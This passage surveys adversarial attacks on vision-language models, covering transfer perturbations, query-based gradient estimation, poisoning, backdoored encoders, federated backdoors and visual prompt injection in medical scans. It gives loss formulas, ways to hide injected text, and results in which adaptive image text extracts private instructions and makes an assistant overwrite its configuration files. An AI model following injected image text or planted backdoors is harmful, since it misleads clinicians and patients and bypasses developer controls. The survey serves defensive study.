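Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found evidence for this explanation while developing M-Attack. Using one encoder instead of three cut the attack's success by about 40%. At every step, M-Attack also takes a random crop of the altered image, enlarges it and matches it to the goal image. This builds up the goal's details within parts of the picture, especially near the centre. Without the crops, the altered image matched the goal most closely on the surrogates but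 did worst on commercial models, because it had overfitted to the surrogates. Perturbations from older, failed attacks looked like uniform noise, and around 20% of the replies to those images used vague words such as "blurry". M-Attack's perturbations contain faint shapes from the goal image, which other encoders are more likely to pick up.

With a budget of 16/255 and 100 image pairs, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of pairs for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% for o1 and 78% for Gemini 2.0. Its success rates were much lower on Claude, at 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the same comparison, AnyAttack, an older method that generates perturbations through large-scale pretraining, reached 42% on GPT-4o, 48% on Gemini 2.0 and 23% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

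These rates use a loose definition of success. The target model captions the altered image and the goal image, and another model scores the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success. They also had people list keywords for each goal image, such as "kid, eating, cake". On GPT-4o, 82% of the captions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, but only 13% matched all of them. So an attacker can usually make the model describe the gist of the goal image, but much less often the details.

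FOA-Attack, which *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) introduced, also matches details. It groups the patch vectors of both images into clusters and uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest overall matching between two sets, to decide which clusters to pull together. The resulting local loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{local}} = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(1-S_{ij}),$$

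where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between cluster $i$ of the altered image and cluster $j$ of the goal image, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight that the matching gives to that pair.

A full matching has to pair every cluster, including those with no real counterpart. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) relaxed this requirement for poorly matched clusters and varied the image's brightness and colour balance during optimisation. They tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 1,000 image pairs at 16/255. M-Attack averaged 34.8%, FOA-Attack 39.7% and their version 75.0%. In a smaller test, removing the local matching lowered the average from 85.5% to 69.2%, and removing the brightness and colour changes lowered it to 67.5%.

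### Results on newer commercial models

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a weakness of M-Attack to its crops. Successive crops can overlap heavily and still give gradients that are almost at right angles, so each step does little to reinforce the last. The paper's M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of several crops at each step and adds a few pictures that resemble the goal image. The table gives attack success rates in percent for 100 image pairs at 16/255, again with a threshold of 0.3. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at low reasoning effort.

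| Target model | AnyAttack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 40 | 44 | 60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19 | 40 | 45 | 61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 | 24 | 22 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 85 | 87 | 97 |
| Grok 4.7 | 49 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 88 | 92 | 95 |

A larger run with 1,000 pairs, which did not include Claude, gave somewhat lower rates for M-Attack-V2: 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 61% on GPT-6 Luna, 97% on Grok 4.7 and 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the 100-pair test, adding two surrogates from outside the CLIP family raised the rates on Astra and Sol to 73% and 75%. How well the GPT-6 models resist the attack therefore depends partly on which surrogates the attacker chooses.

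Resistance has not been consistent across models from the same maker either, so a robustness test on one version of a model is a poor guide to the next. In 2025, M-Attack worked on almost every pair for GPT-4o and about a third for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the newer models the order is reversed, with success rates of 40% for GPT-6 Astra and 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two studies used different judge models, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

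Reasoning doesn't seem to help much, because the encoder has already produced misleading vectors by the time it starts. OpenAI's o3 can zoom in on parts of an image and sometimes inspected suspicious-looking areas, but M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 98% of pairs.

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their own attack on five recent models, with 1,000 pairs at 16/255. It succeeded on 56% to 61% of pairs for three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% for Claude Opus 5 and 81% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. They required a similarity of 0.5, so these rates cannot be compared with those in the table.

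The choice of threshold does not explain every disagreement between the two studies. AnyAttack scored under 1% on all six commercial models in Jia and colleagues' main comparison, compared with 19% to 49% in the table above. Its average caption similarity in their tests was at most 0.032, so no more than about 11% of the captions could have reached even 0.3. The target models differed, which may account for some of the gap. Jia and colleagues also ran AnyAttack with their own choice of surrogates, which may have suited it badly. An attack's success rate can depend as much on how someone ran it as on how well the target resists it.

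The attack's success depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of pairs for the GPT-6 models, 69% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98% for Grok 4.7. At 4/255, it reached 57% on Grok and no more than 20% on the others. These tests did not include Claude. People who knew that some of the images were altered picked out 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. A light version of the attack took only about 24 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card.

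### Where transfer breaks down

Transfer is less reliable when the surrogate and the target depend on different parts of the image. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) mapped the most important fifth of the patches for several models and measured their overlap (shared area divided by combined area). The overlap between LLaVA and a CLIP encoder was 0.112, while two random selections of that size would score about 0.111. An attacker who concentrated on the patches that mattered to CLIP would therefore have been no more likely to hit LLaVA's than by choosing at random. A map of the regions that best match a written caption did better, with an overlap of 0.223, which means a little over a third of the selected patches were shared.

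The Grounding-Driven Attack therefore captions the image first and puts most of the perturbation in the regions that match the caption. It then pushes the perturbed image's vectors away from those of both the caption and the original image. With one CLIP surrogate, this untargeted attack succeeded on 55.4% of images for LLaVA, 41.2% for InternVL3 and 39.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. The higher rate for LLaVA fits the shared-pretraining explanation, because LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP model. With three surrogates and randomly varied inputs, the attack reached 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. The best competing attack reached 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7% on the same models.

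Zhang and colleagues give the budget as 8/255, but in their method this is an average over the image. Each background pixel gets a fifth of that amount, and the matching regions share the rest. If those regions covered a quarter of the image and shared the rest evenly, their pixels could change by about 27/255. The comparison with attacks that keep every pixel within 8/255 therefore favors the new method, and its changes may be easier to see.

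A service may also compress or filter an image before the model receives it, but ordinary compression appears too weak to rely on. Jia and colleagues tested both on the six commercial models from their main comparison, where their attack averaged 85.5% success on 100 pairs. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered this only to 80.3%, while a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%. The effect also varies by model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the same JPEG setting reduced M-Attack-V2's success from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5 Pro but barely changed it on GPT-4o.

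The effect of resizing is harder to judge. M-Attack repeatedly crops and enlarges the image while it computes the perturbation, which probably helps the perturbation survive later resizing. But the source images in these tests were usually only 224 pixels wide, so few services would need to shrink them. A perturbation spread over a large scan or street photograph might lose more of its effect when shrunk.

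Transfer attacks still give an attacker little control over which medical error a model makes. Zhao and colleagues altered chest X-rays and succeeded on 97% of them against GPT-4o, 95% against Gemini 2.5 and 83% against Claude 3.7. But the goal images were everyday photographs, and a clinician would notice a report that described an X-ray as a street scene. Changing "tumour" to "no abnormality" requires much finer control. In *When Background Matters* (2026), the MedFocusLeak study, M-Attack misled GPT-5 on medical images about half as often as it misled the open InternVL-8B.

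### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker with no good surrogate can experiment on the target itself. The attacker adds a faint pattern $u$ to the image, records how the model's output changes, and repeats the test with the pattern subtracted. In a common form of this method, the two queries give an estimate of the gradient along that pattern:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+\sigma u) - L(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\,u,$$

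where $L$ is the loss from earlier and $\sigma$ is a small number that sets the strength of the pattern.

To make this estimate, the attacker must see small changes in the model's output. Suppose the model gives the correct option, B, a probability of 0.62 with the pattern added and 0.60 with it subtracted. The attacker learns to subtract the pattern. If the service returned only the letter, both queries would return "B" and the attacker could not tell whether to add or subtract it.

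*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (ICML 2026) tested this kind of attack on MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-Instruct 4B. The attack used only the scores a model assigns to each possible next token. It changed over 40% of previously correct answers to multiple-choice questions from the MedXpertQA benchmark, whose images included radiology, pathology and electrocardiograms. Attacks that could change colours worked better than attacks limited to brightness, which had fewer ways to alter the image.

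A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and testing each one separately would take two queries per value, or 301,056 queries for a single step. To avoid this, the study restricts the search to low-frequency patterns, which vary smoothly across the image. A 16-by-16 colour grid, for example, has only 768 values. An attack that tried 20 patterns per step for 50 steps, with two queries per pattern, would still send 2,000 nearly identical images to change one answer, whereas a transfer attack might send only one. A provider that kept logs could look for such repetition.

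Multiple choice also favours the attacker, because a single token decides the answer, which is not true of a free-text radiology report. Some of the correct answers may have been near-guesses, with another option almost as likely, and a small change to the input would be enough to alter those.

The result still weakens the case for treating secret weights as a protection. An attacker without the weights cannot compute an exact gradient, but can approximate one if the service publishes scores. Withholding the scores is therefore a reasonable but partial safeguard, because an attacker can still search using the answers alone, although this takes more queries, and a transfer attack needs no scores.

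### Poisoned data and altered components

Developers train vision-language models on very large collections of images and text, and an attacker may be able to add some image-caption pairs to these collections. A crude attack attaches false captions to real pictures, which a reviewer could spot. Shadowcast, a poisoning method for vision-language models, instead uses captions that match what the images appear to show, but slightly perturbs each image so that it has the vector of something else. For example, a photograph of healthy skin, captioned as healthy, could have the vector of a malignant mole. A model trained on enough such pairs would tend to describe real malignant moles as healthy.

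The attacker then doesn't need to alter the patient's photograph, so a check for altered inputs would find nothing. However, the attacker has to get the pairs into the training set, and the perturbation has to work on the developer's encoder. If that encoder is private, the attacker again depends on transfer.

Reused encoders offer another way in. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in training, that a chosen trigger sets off. An attacker can take a public encoder $f$, train an altered copy $f'$ and publish the copy. One possible objective is

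$$\min_{f'}\; \sum_x \bigl[1-\cos\bigl(f'(x\oplus t),\, f(x_{\text{goal}})\bigr)\bigr] + \lambda \sum_x \bigl[1-\cos\bigl(f'(x),\, f(x)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $x \oplus t$ is an image with the trigger $t$ added, such as a small patch. The first sum gives every triggered image the vector of the goal image. The second keeps the vectors of ordinary images as they were, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A developer who connected the copy to a language model would see normal results on ordinary test images. The attack fails if the developer downloads the original, and further training of the encoder may weaken the backdoor. In driving models, the trigger can even be a physical object.

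### Attacks from inside federated medical training

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling patient data. Each hospital trains a copy on its own images and sends the weights to a server, which combines them and sends the result back. Every hospital therefore has the shared model's weights, so an attacker who compromises one hospital's computer gets white-box access.

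*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) simulated five hospitals that trained CLIP-based classifiers on small medical images. When their parameters were combined by weighted average, the standard method, the model classified 84.7% of colon tissue images correctly. Projected gradient descent reduced this to 37.8% with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) and to 12.4% with a budget of 0.05. For CT images of organs, the same budgets reduced accuracy from 90.1% to 77.0% and 49.1%, respectively.

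These rates may understate the danger. At the largest budget, the attack took ten steps of at most 0.003, so it could change a pixel by no more than 0.03, although 0.05 was allowed. On the CT images, a single large step did more damage than ten small ones at the two lower budgets, another sign that the iterative attack was weaker than it could have been. The experiments altered images at test time, although Fime and colleagues also describe perturbations as spreading through the shared model. The results therefore show what an insider can do with the weights, which would be the same if the hospitals had trained the model centrally and distributed it.

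The backdoor experiment does corrupt the shared model. On colon tissue, the backdoor worked on 99.9% of triggered images under plain averaging, but accuracy on clean images fell from 84.7% to 18.7%, which any hospital would notice. On kidney cells, the backdoor had a 100% success rate under two of the four training methods, and clean accuracy for both was 32.07% at every attack strength. Those models were probably giving the same answer to every image, with or without the trigger.

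The results are more worrying with FedProx, a training method that discourages each hospital's copy from drifting far from the shared model. The backdoor worked on 99.8% of triggered kidney-cell images while clean accuracy fell only from 46.0% to 45.0%, though few hospitals would use a model that inaccurate. On colon tissue, where FedProx was more accurate, the backdoor worked roughly half the time and clean accuracy stayed at about 76%. With a method that keeps each hospital's final classifier local, the backdoor's success rate on colon tissue was between 9% and 11%. A compromised hospital can thus plant a backdoor that ordinary accuracy checks would miss, but its success rate depends heavily on the task and the training method.

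| Route | Access required | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Public encoders and a way to submit an image | M-Attack-V2 at 16/255: 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Varies by target and budget; poor control over details |
| Queries | Repeated queries and next-token scores | Over 40% of correct answers changed on MedGemma and Qwen3-VL | Many similar queries; tested on multiple choice |
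| Poisoned pairs | A way into the training data | Shadowcast's method | Pairs must enter the training set and suit the encoder |
| Backdoored encoder | A developer who downloads the altered copy | The principle of matching triggered images to a goal vector | Fails with the original encoder; further training may weaken it |
| Federated training | Control of one participant | FedProx backdoor: 99.8% on kidney cells, about half on colon tissue | Often ruins clean accuracy; depends on the training method |

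## Misleading text placed inside the image

In visual prompt injection, an attacker places text in an image that the model treats as an instruction or as evidence. For example, an attacker could add the word "benign" to a photograph of a melanoma without changing the melanoma itself. This takes only an image editor and a chance to alter the file before the model receives it. The attacker does not need gradients, a surrogate model or access to the training data. Misdirecting a vehicle or robot does not even require access to the file, because the attacker can put a written sign in front of its camera.

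### Labels, false statements and orders

Developers want vision-language models to read the text in images because it often contains information the model needs, such as a speed limit, the labels on a chart's axis or the "L" that marks the patient's left side on an X-ray. Most of this text is true, so a model that relies on it will usually answer better than one that ignores it. But the text itself doesn't show whether it is true. For example, the words "No bleeding detected" look the same whether a working monitor or an attacker put them on the screen.

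The model also has no dependable way to tell where a piece of text came from, because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the visual tokens all reach the language model in one sequence. Databases solve a similar problem with parameterized queries, which keep commands apart from data, so a name typed into a form cannot run as a command. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI systems, the security non-profit OWASP sees no clean equivalent for language models.

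*Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) looks inside several models for the signal that carries text read from an image. It reports that a single direction in the models' internal vectors captured up to 72.9% of the signal's variance, and that directions found on one dataset also worked on others. Removing the signal from Qwen3-VL-4B improved its counting by up to 6.9 percentage points, which suggests that reading can interfere with other visual processing. Removing the signal would be a poor defence, though, because the model would presumably lose the text of accurate labels as well as false ones.

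When text and image disagree, models tend to follow the text. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, found this in ten models across four visual tasks and called it "blind faith in text". They varied the text accompanying the image, so their result is only indirect evidence about text inside the image.

Misleading text can act as evidence or as a command. A false label that reads "no polyp" is evidence that the model may repeat. A command tells the model what to do, for example to describe a diseased organ as healthy. A model trained to ignore every command it finds in an image might still accept a false label, because it is meant to use labels.

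OWASP's current definition covers both. Prompt injection occurs when input changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the list of risks that OWASP (2026) published in August. The input can come from someone other than the user, and it need not be visible or readable to people. Respan notes that the new edition also adds instructions hidden in images and audio. The previous edition, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, referred to "user prompts", which poorly describes a tampered scan that a doctor uploads in good faith.

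OWASP ranks prompt injection first among its ten risks, but three quarters of the score came from a vote by practitioners and the rest from a record of 6,639 classified incidents. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to companies defending against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few people were attempting such attacks.

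### Missed cancers and false tumours

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether injected commands could make models miss cancers. They asked four models to describe images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients, three patients for each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and skin photographs. The injected text told the model to name the organ but call it healthy. They made 594 attacks, placing this text in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in another image sent just before. A physician judged whether each answer missed the lesion. An answer did not count as a miss if the model refused to give a false answer or said that it was ignoring the lesion as instructed.

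| Model | Lesions missed without injection (%) | Lesions missed with injection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

The study defines attack success as the increase in the miss rate, which was 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core. Reka Core looks more resistant only because it missed more lesions before the attack. Assuming each model still missed the lesions it had missed before, the attack made both models miss about 86% of the lesions they had originally found.

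Text in a preceding image did less harm than text in the prompt or in the image itself. The attacks' average success rate also varied by type of image, from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for tissue slides. But with three patients per type, only the difference between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant. The 594 attacks reuse the same 18 cases with different placements, styles and repeat runs, so they are much weaker evidence about cancer images in general than 594 separate cases would be. Every patient had cancer, so the study could measure missed lesions but not false alarms.

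False alarms were the main error in a larger study of brain scans. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, asked ten models whether each of 600 MRI studies showed a tumour. The five conditions included clean scans, scans with a visible radiology report added, scans with text that people could not perceive, and a defensive prompt. None of the models had been validated for clinical diagnosis. On clean scans, their median accuracy was only 69%, and the median model correctly identified 59% of the tumour-free scans.

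When the image included the visible report, all ten models reported a tumour in every tumour-free scan, so their specificity fell to zero. The median attack success rate was 97%.

### How long the text stays on screen

In video, an attacker can also choose when to show the text. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies. The eight tasks included detecting bleeding, finding polyps and noticing a sponge or needle still inside the patient. Unlike the oncology study, this one used false evidence, in the form of a small box in the top corner that resembled the status line of an automated detection system and gave the wrong result.

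The table shows each model's accuracy across all tasks, in percent, by how long the box was visible. Qwen's figures leave out the 7% of its outputs that the service censored.

| Model | No box | First frame only | Last frame only | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 71 | 73 | 54 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 61 | 57 | 29 | 22 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 44 | 39 | 30 | 24 |
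| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70 | 39 | 59 | 26 | 16 |

Most clips lasted 30 seconds and ran at 25 frames per second, so a single frame was one of 750 and appeared for 0.04 seconds. Misleading text in just the first frame still lowered Qwen's score by 31 percentage points, and text in just the last frame lowered o4-mini-high's by 26 points. One frame may matter so much because video services often pass the model only a sample of the frames. Putting the text in half the frames lowered scores nearly as much as putting it in all of them.

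Zhang and colleagues also put a false statement into the typed question. Accuracy fell to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to between 21% and 26% for the other models, close to the results for a text box that stayed on screen throughout the video. The wording differed between the two tests, but writing in the video seems to have influenced the models about as much as a statement from the user.

Misleading text caused models both to miss bleeding and to report bleeding that wasn't there. In a smaller test, the researchers used ten clips with bleeding and ten without, and ran each three times. On the bleeding clips, text falsely saying there was no bleeding reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77% and o4-mini-high's from 80% to 50%. On the clips without bleeding, text falsely reporting bleeding reduced accuracy from 90% to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 97% to 50% for o4-mini-high and from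 70% to 3% for Qwen. Each clip accounts for ten percentage points, so the differences between models are rough.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses sometimes included a warning that the overlay did not match the video. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often this happened, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence of how common such attacks are in practice.

### Text that people overlook

A radiologist who sees an instruction printed across a scan will probably discard the image, so an attacker has reason to hide the text. Clusmann and colleagues tried tiny letters, and also dark grey letters that were 17 of 255 brightness levels lighter than their black background. Many transfer attacks limit the change to each pixel to about the same amount (16/255), but here the changed pixels spell words.

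Low contrast barely weakened the attack on GPT-4o and Reka Core. It protected the Claude models, cutting the miss rate from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus probably failed to read the faint text, since it missed even more lesions (35%) with no injection. The drop below 35% is a sign of how noisy results from 18 cases are.

On the brain scans, text that human reviewers could not perceive was less effective than the visible report, but its median attack success rate was still 57%. The median false-positive rate, the share of tumour-free scans that a model classified as showing a tumour, rose from about 41% on unaltered scans to 84%.

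The surgical study also tested two less obvious versions of the false status, again on ten clips with bleeding. One looked like a routine equipment readout, and the other used red letters a fifth of the normal size. o4-mini-high was right 50% of the time with either the readout or the obvious box. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 93% of the time with the readout and 87% with the small letters, compared with 77% with the box.

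Zhang and colleagues conclude that the discreet versions of the misleading text caused clinically relevant declines in every model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, the readout produced two wrong answers in 30 runs. The evidence of a decline is stronger for o4-mini-high and Qwen. They also infer that surgical staff would struggle to spot such text, but did not test any staff.

### Observations that agree with the false label

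In the bleeding test, Zhang and colleagues asked each model to assess the fluid's colour, flow, source and quantity before saying whether there was bleeding. On clean clips, both Gemini models got all four observations and the verdict right every time. With the false all-clear on screen, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to between 73% and 90% on the observations and to 77% on the verdict. The accuracy of o4-mini-high fell from 73% to 37% on flow and from 73% to 33% on quantity, and its verdict accuracy also fell to 37%. Across the models, accuracy fell less on colour than on flow or quantity.

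The injected text therefore changed the intermediate observations as well as the final answer. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as damage to perception early in processing, but the test cannot establish that, because written reasoning is also output. A model might represent the blood correctly and still write observations that fit the label, which was in its input from the start. Distinguishing between these explanations would require examining the model's internal vectors.

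The study proposes an automatic check that flags cases where the model's observations contradict its verdict, such as when it describes flowing red fluid and then concludes "no bleeding". This would catch some attacks, since Qwen described the colour correctly in 87% of runs but gave the right verdict in only 67%. It would miss any case in which the observations had also changed to match the wrong verdict.

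Asking for step-by-step reasoning was not a reliable defence on its own. With the false label on screen, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

### Defensive prompts and supervising models

Clusmann and colleagues tested two simple safeguards, separately and together. The first was a sentence reminding the model to follow the highest ethical standards. The second used another copy of the model to check the image for malicious content and then either repeat the first answer or give its own. Neither safeguard helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, and nor did combining them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder reduced the share of successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8%. Some of the remaining failures may have been ordinary mistakes, because that model missed 17% of lesions even without an attack.

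The supervisor probably failed because it was not an independent check. It had the same weights as the model it supervised and received the same image, with the same instruction written on it.

Akbasli and colleagues tested a more elaborate defensive prompt with several stages. Against the hidden text, it lowered the median attack success rate from 57% to 44% and raised median accuracy from 43% to 56%. Median accuracy on clean scans was 69%, so the prompt recovered about half of the loss. The median false-positive rate was still 67%, and three of the ten models still reported a tumour in every tumour-free scan.

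A defensive prompt is part of the same input sequence as the attacker's text, so both can still influence the model's output. A warning about suspicious instructions may also do little against a false report, which contains no instructions. Akbasli and colleagues conclude that defensive prompts offer too little protection and call for safeguards in the surrounding system, such as treating text in images as untrusted input.

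### One false word on 2026 models

Later models were also vulnerable. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, used a similar set of 18 cancer cases and combined injections in the prompt with injections in the image. The injections' success rates were 38% for MedGemma, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4, 57% for GPT-5 and 69% for Claude Opus 4.1. They suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant, but one medical model is weak evidence for that. Pixel perturbations prepared on surrogate models were less effective than injection, succeeding on 17% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.1 and 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.

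The most extreme result comes from Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, who took images of 26 benign moles and 26 melanomas and wrote the opposite diagnosis, a single word, in small letters in a corner of each. In April 2026 they tested the ordinary web versions of three models, which newer releases have since replaced. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7, from 59.0% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.3% to 1.9% for GPT-5.4. Putting the word in the file's metadata instead had practically the same effect, so cropping or covering visible text would not be enough.

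The models could recognise little in the images that would counter the misleading word. Guessing would have scored 50% on this balanced set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas even without an attack. A model that recognised melanomas well might resist the attack better, although the GPT-4o results above show that performing well without an attack does not guarantee this.

Güler and colleagues describe their test as a worst case because the attacker has to know the true diagnosis to write its opposite. An attacker who wants every answer wrong does need to know it, but one who only wants to hide cancers does not, and could write "benign" on every image. Text that no attacker wrote could also influence the answer, such as a diagnosis left on a screenshot from a teaching file or a descriptive file name from an earlier report.

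The errors came without the usual warning signs. Average stated confidence was at least as high as on clean images. Average accuracy across seven other fields, such as lesion site and patient age, changed by only 1.6 percentage points, so the rest of the output looked no different. Repeating the question did not reveal the errors either. On clean images, the models gave inconsistent answers across three attempts in 15% to 25% of cases, but on altered images they gave the same answer every time in at least 98%. A user who treated consistent answers as a sign of reliability would therefore have trusted the model more when it was wrong.

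### Plain orders and adaptive orders

Orders written in images were much less effective on the same generation of models, at least when worded plainly. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100 document images with an ordinary question about each. The injected text was meant to make the model reveal private information from its developer's instructions or issue an exact tool call (a command to a piece of software). Plain orders never extracted the private information, and they produced the tool call in 0% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 9% for GPT-5.5 and 18% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

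Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a false label almost every time in the skin study but rarely followed a plain instruction in this one. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may treat writing in an image as document content rather than as an instruction, which would account for both results. The comparison is loose because an exact tool call is far harder to produce than one of two diagnoses. A proper test would use the same images and the same question for both instructions and false labels.

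The models also followed orders in the image more often when the attacker could experiment. In the adaptive version of the attack, a second language model rewrote the text in response to the target's replies, with up to 1,600 attempts per task. This attack extracted the private information in 90% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It triggered the tool call in 47% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text refined for one image still worked on a different image and question in 30% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the user will ask.

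Even this version uses no gradients. Chen and colleagues also tried three attacks that prepare pixel changes on public models. Two never succeeded, and the third succeeded at most 10% of the time. Perturbations can shift the gist of a model's output, as the caption tests showed, but it is much harder to make a model produce exact wording with them than by writing on the image.

A final test targeted a simulated software assistant that had been instructed to disregard orders from outsiders. Adaptive text messages alone never made the GPT-5.5 version overwrite its own configuration files, but they made the Gemini 3.1 Pro version do so in 32% of tasks. When the attacker sent an image along with a message, the rates rose to 90% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A system that resists injection through typed text may therefore still be vulnerable to it through images.

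## Small image changes that alter a medical reading

Faint pixel changes to a scan are harder to spot than an added word such as "benign," which a careful reader might find. Researchers have adapted this kind of attack to medical images, which differ from the everyday photographs used in most attack studies.

A diagnosis may depend on a tiny finding. If a service shrinks a 43-centimetre-square chest X-ray to 448 by 448 pixels, a nodule one centimetre wide is about 10 pixels across, smaller than one 14-pixel patch. Nearly everything else in the image is background, such as healthy tissue or the black area outside the body, and an attacker can alter that background without changing the nodule.

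Greyscale images are harder to attack because coloured noise stands out on them, as does texture in smooth dark areas. Attacks limited to brightness were also weaker in *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*. Changes are easier to hide in ultrasound images, which are naturally grainy. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* describes an attack that exploits this grain, though the model it targets only outlines nodules and isn't a vision-language model.

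An attack that can change any part of an image may concentrate on the anatomy. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that perturbations of chest X-rays with a budget of 0.021 (about 5/255) concentrated in the anatomically informative regions. MedFocusLeak, which Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues introduced in *When Background Matters*, instead changes only the background.

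### How MedFocusLeak works

MedFocusLeak is a transfer attack that uses four public CLIP encoders as surrogates.

The attacker first needs a false finding that a clinician might believe. A language model creates one by making small edits to a correct description, such as changing "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate". The attacker then prints the edited description on a blank white image and optimises the picture and the wording in turn to produce the target image $x_{\text{target}}$.

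Next, a public program called MedSAM outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis. From the remaining background, the attack selects the ten largest square patches it can find and alters pixels only there:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{clip}(x + M \odot \delta).$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the chosen squares and 0 elsewhere, so it cancels any change to the lesion. Clipping keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range.

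The attack then pulls random crops of the altered scan towards the target, much as M-Attack does:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{loc}} = -\,\mathbb E_{\tau}\bigl[\cos\bigl(E(\tau(x_{\text{adv}})),\, E(\tau(x_{\text{target}}))\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $E$ is a surrogate encoder and $\tau$ is a random crop and resize. This target is a picture of written words, so the attack may be a hidden relative of visual prompt injection. An altered patch of background could influence the model a little like a caption too faint to see.

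A model might still rely on the untouched lesion, so the last component penalises attention to it:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{loc}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\log A_{\text{fg}} - \log A_{\text{bg}}\bigr).$$

$A_{\text{fg}}$ is the total attention on the diagnostic region, $A_{\text{bg}}$ is the total on the background, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. If the lesion region gets 60% of the attention and the background 40%, the term in brackets is 0.41. At 20% and 80%, it is −1.39. The attack minimises the loss, so it shifts attention towards the background. Unlike the penalty in Attention Hijacking, this one has no threshold and moves attention from one part of the image to another.

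It is unclear where the method's attention weights come from. They are meant to come from the final layer that combines image and text, but CLIP encodes images and captions separately and has no such layer. Ghosh and colleagues name no other surrogate that could have supplied them.

### Scores on six models

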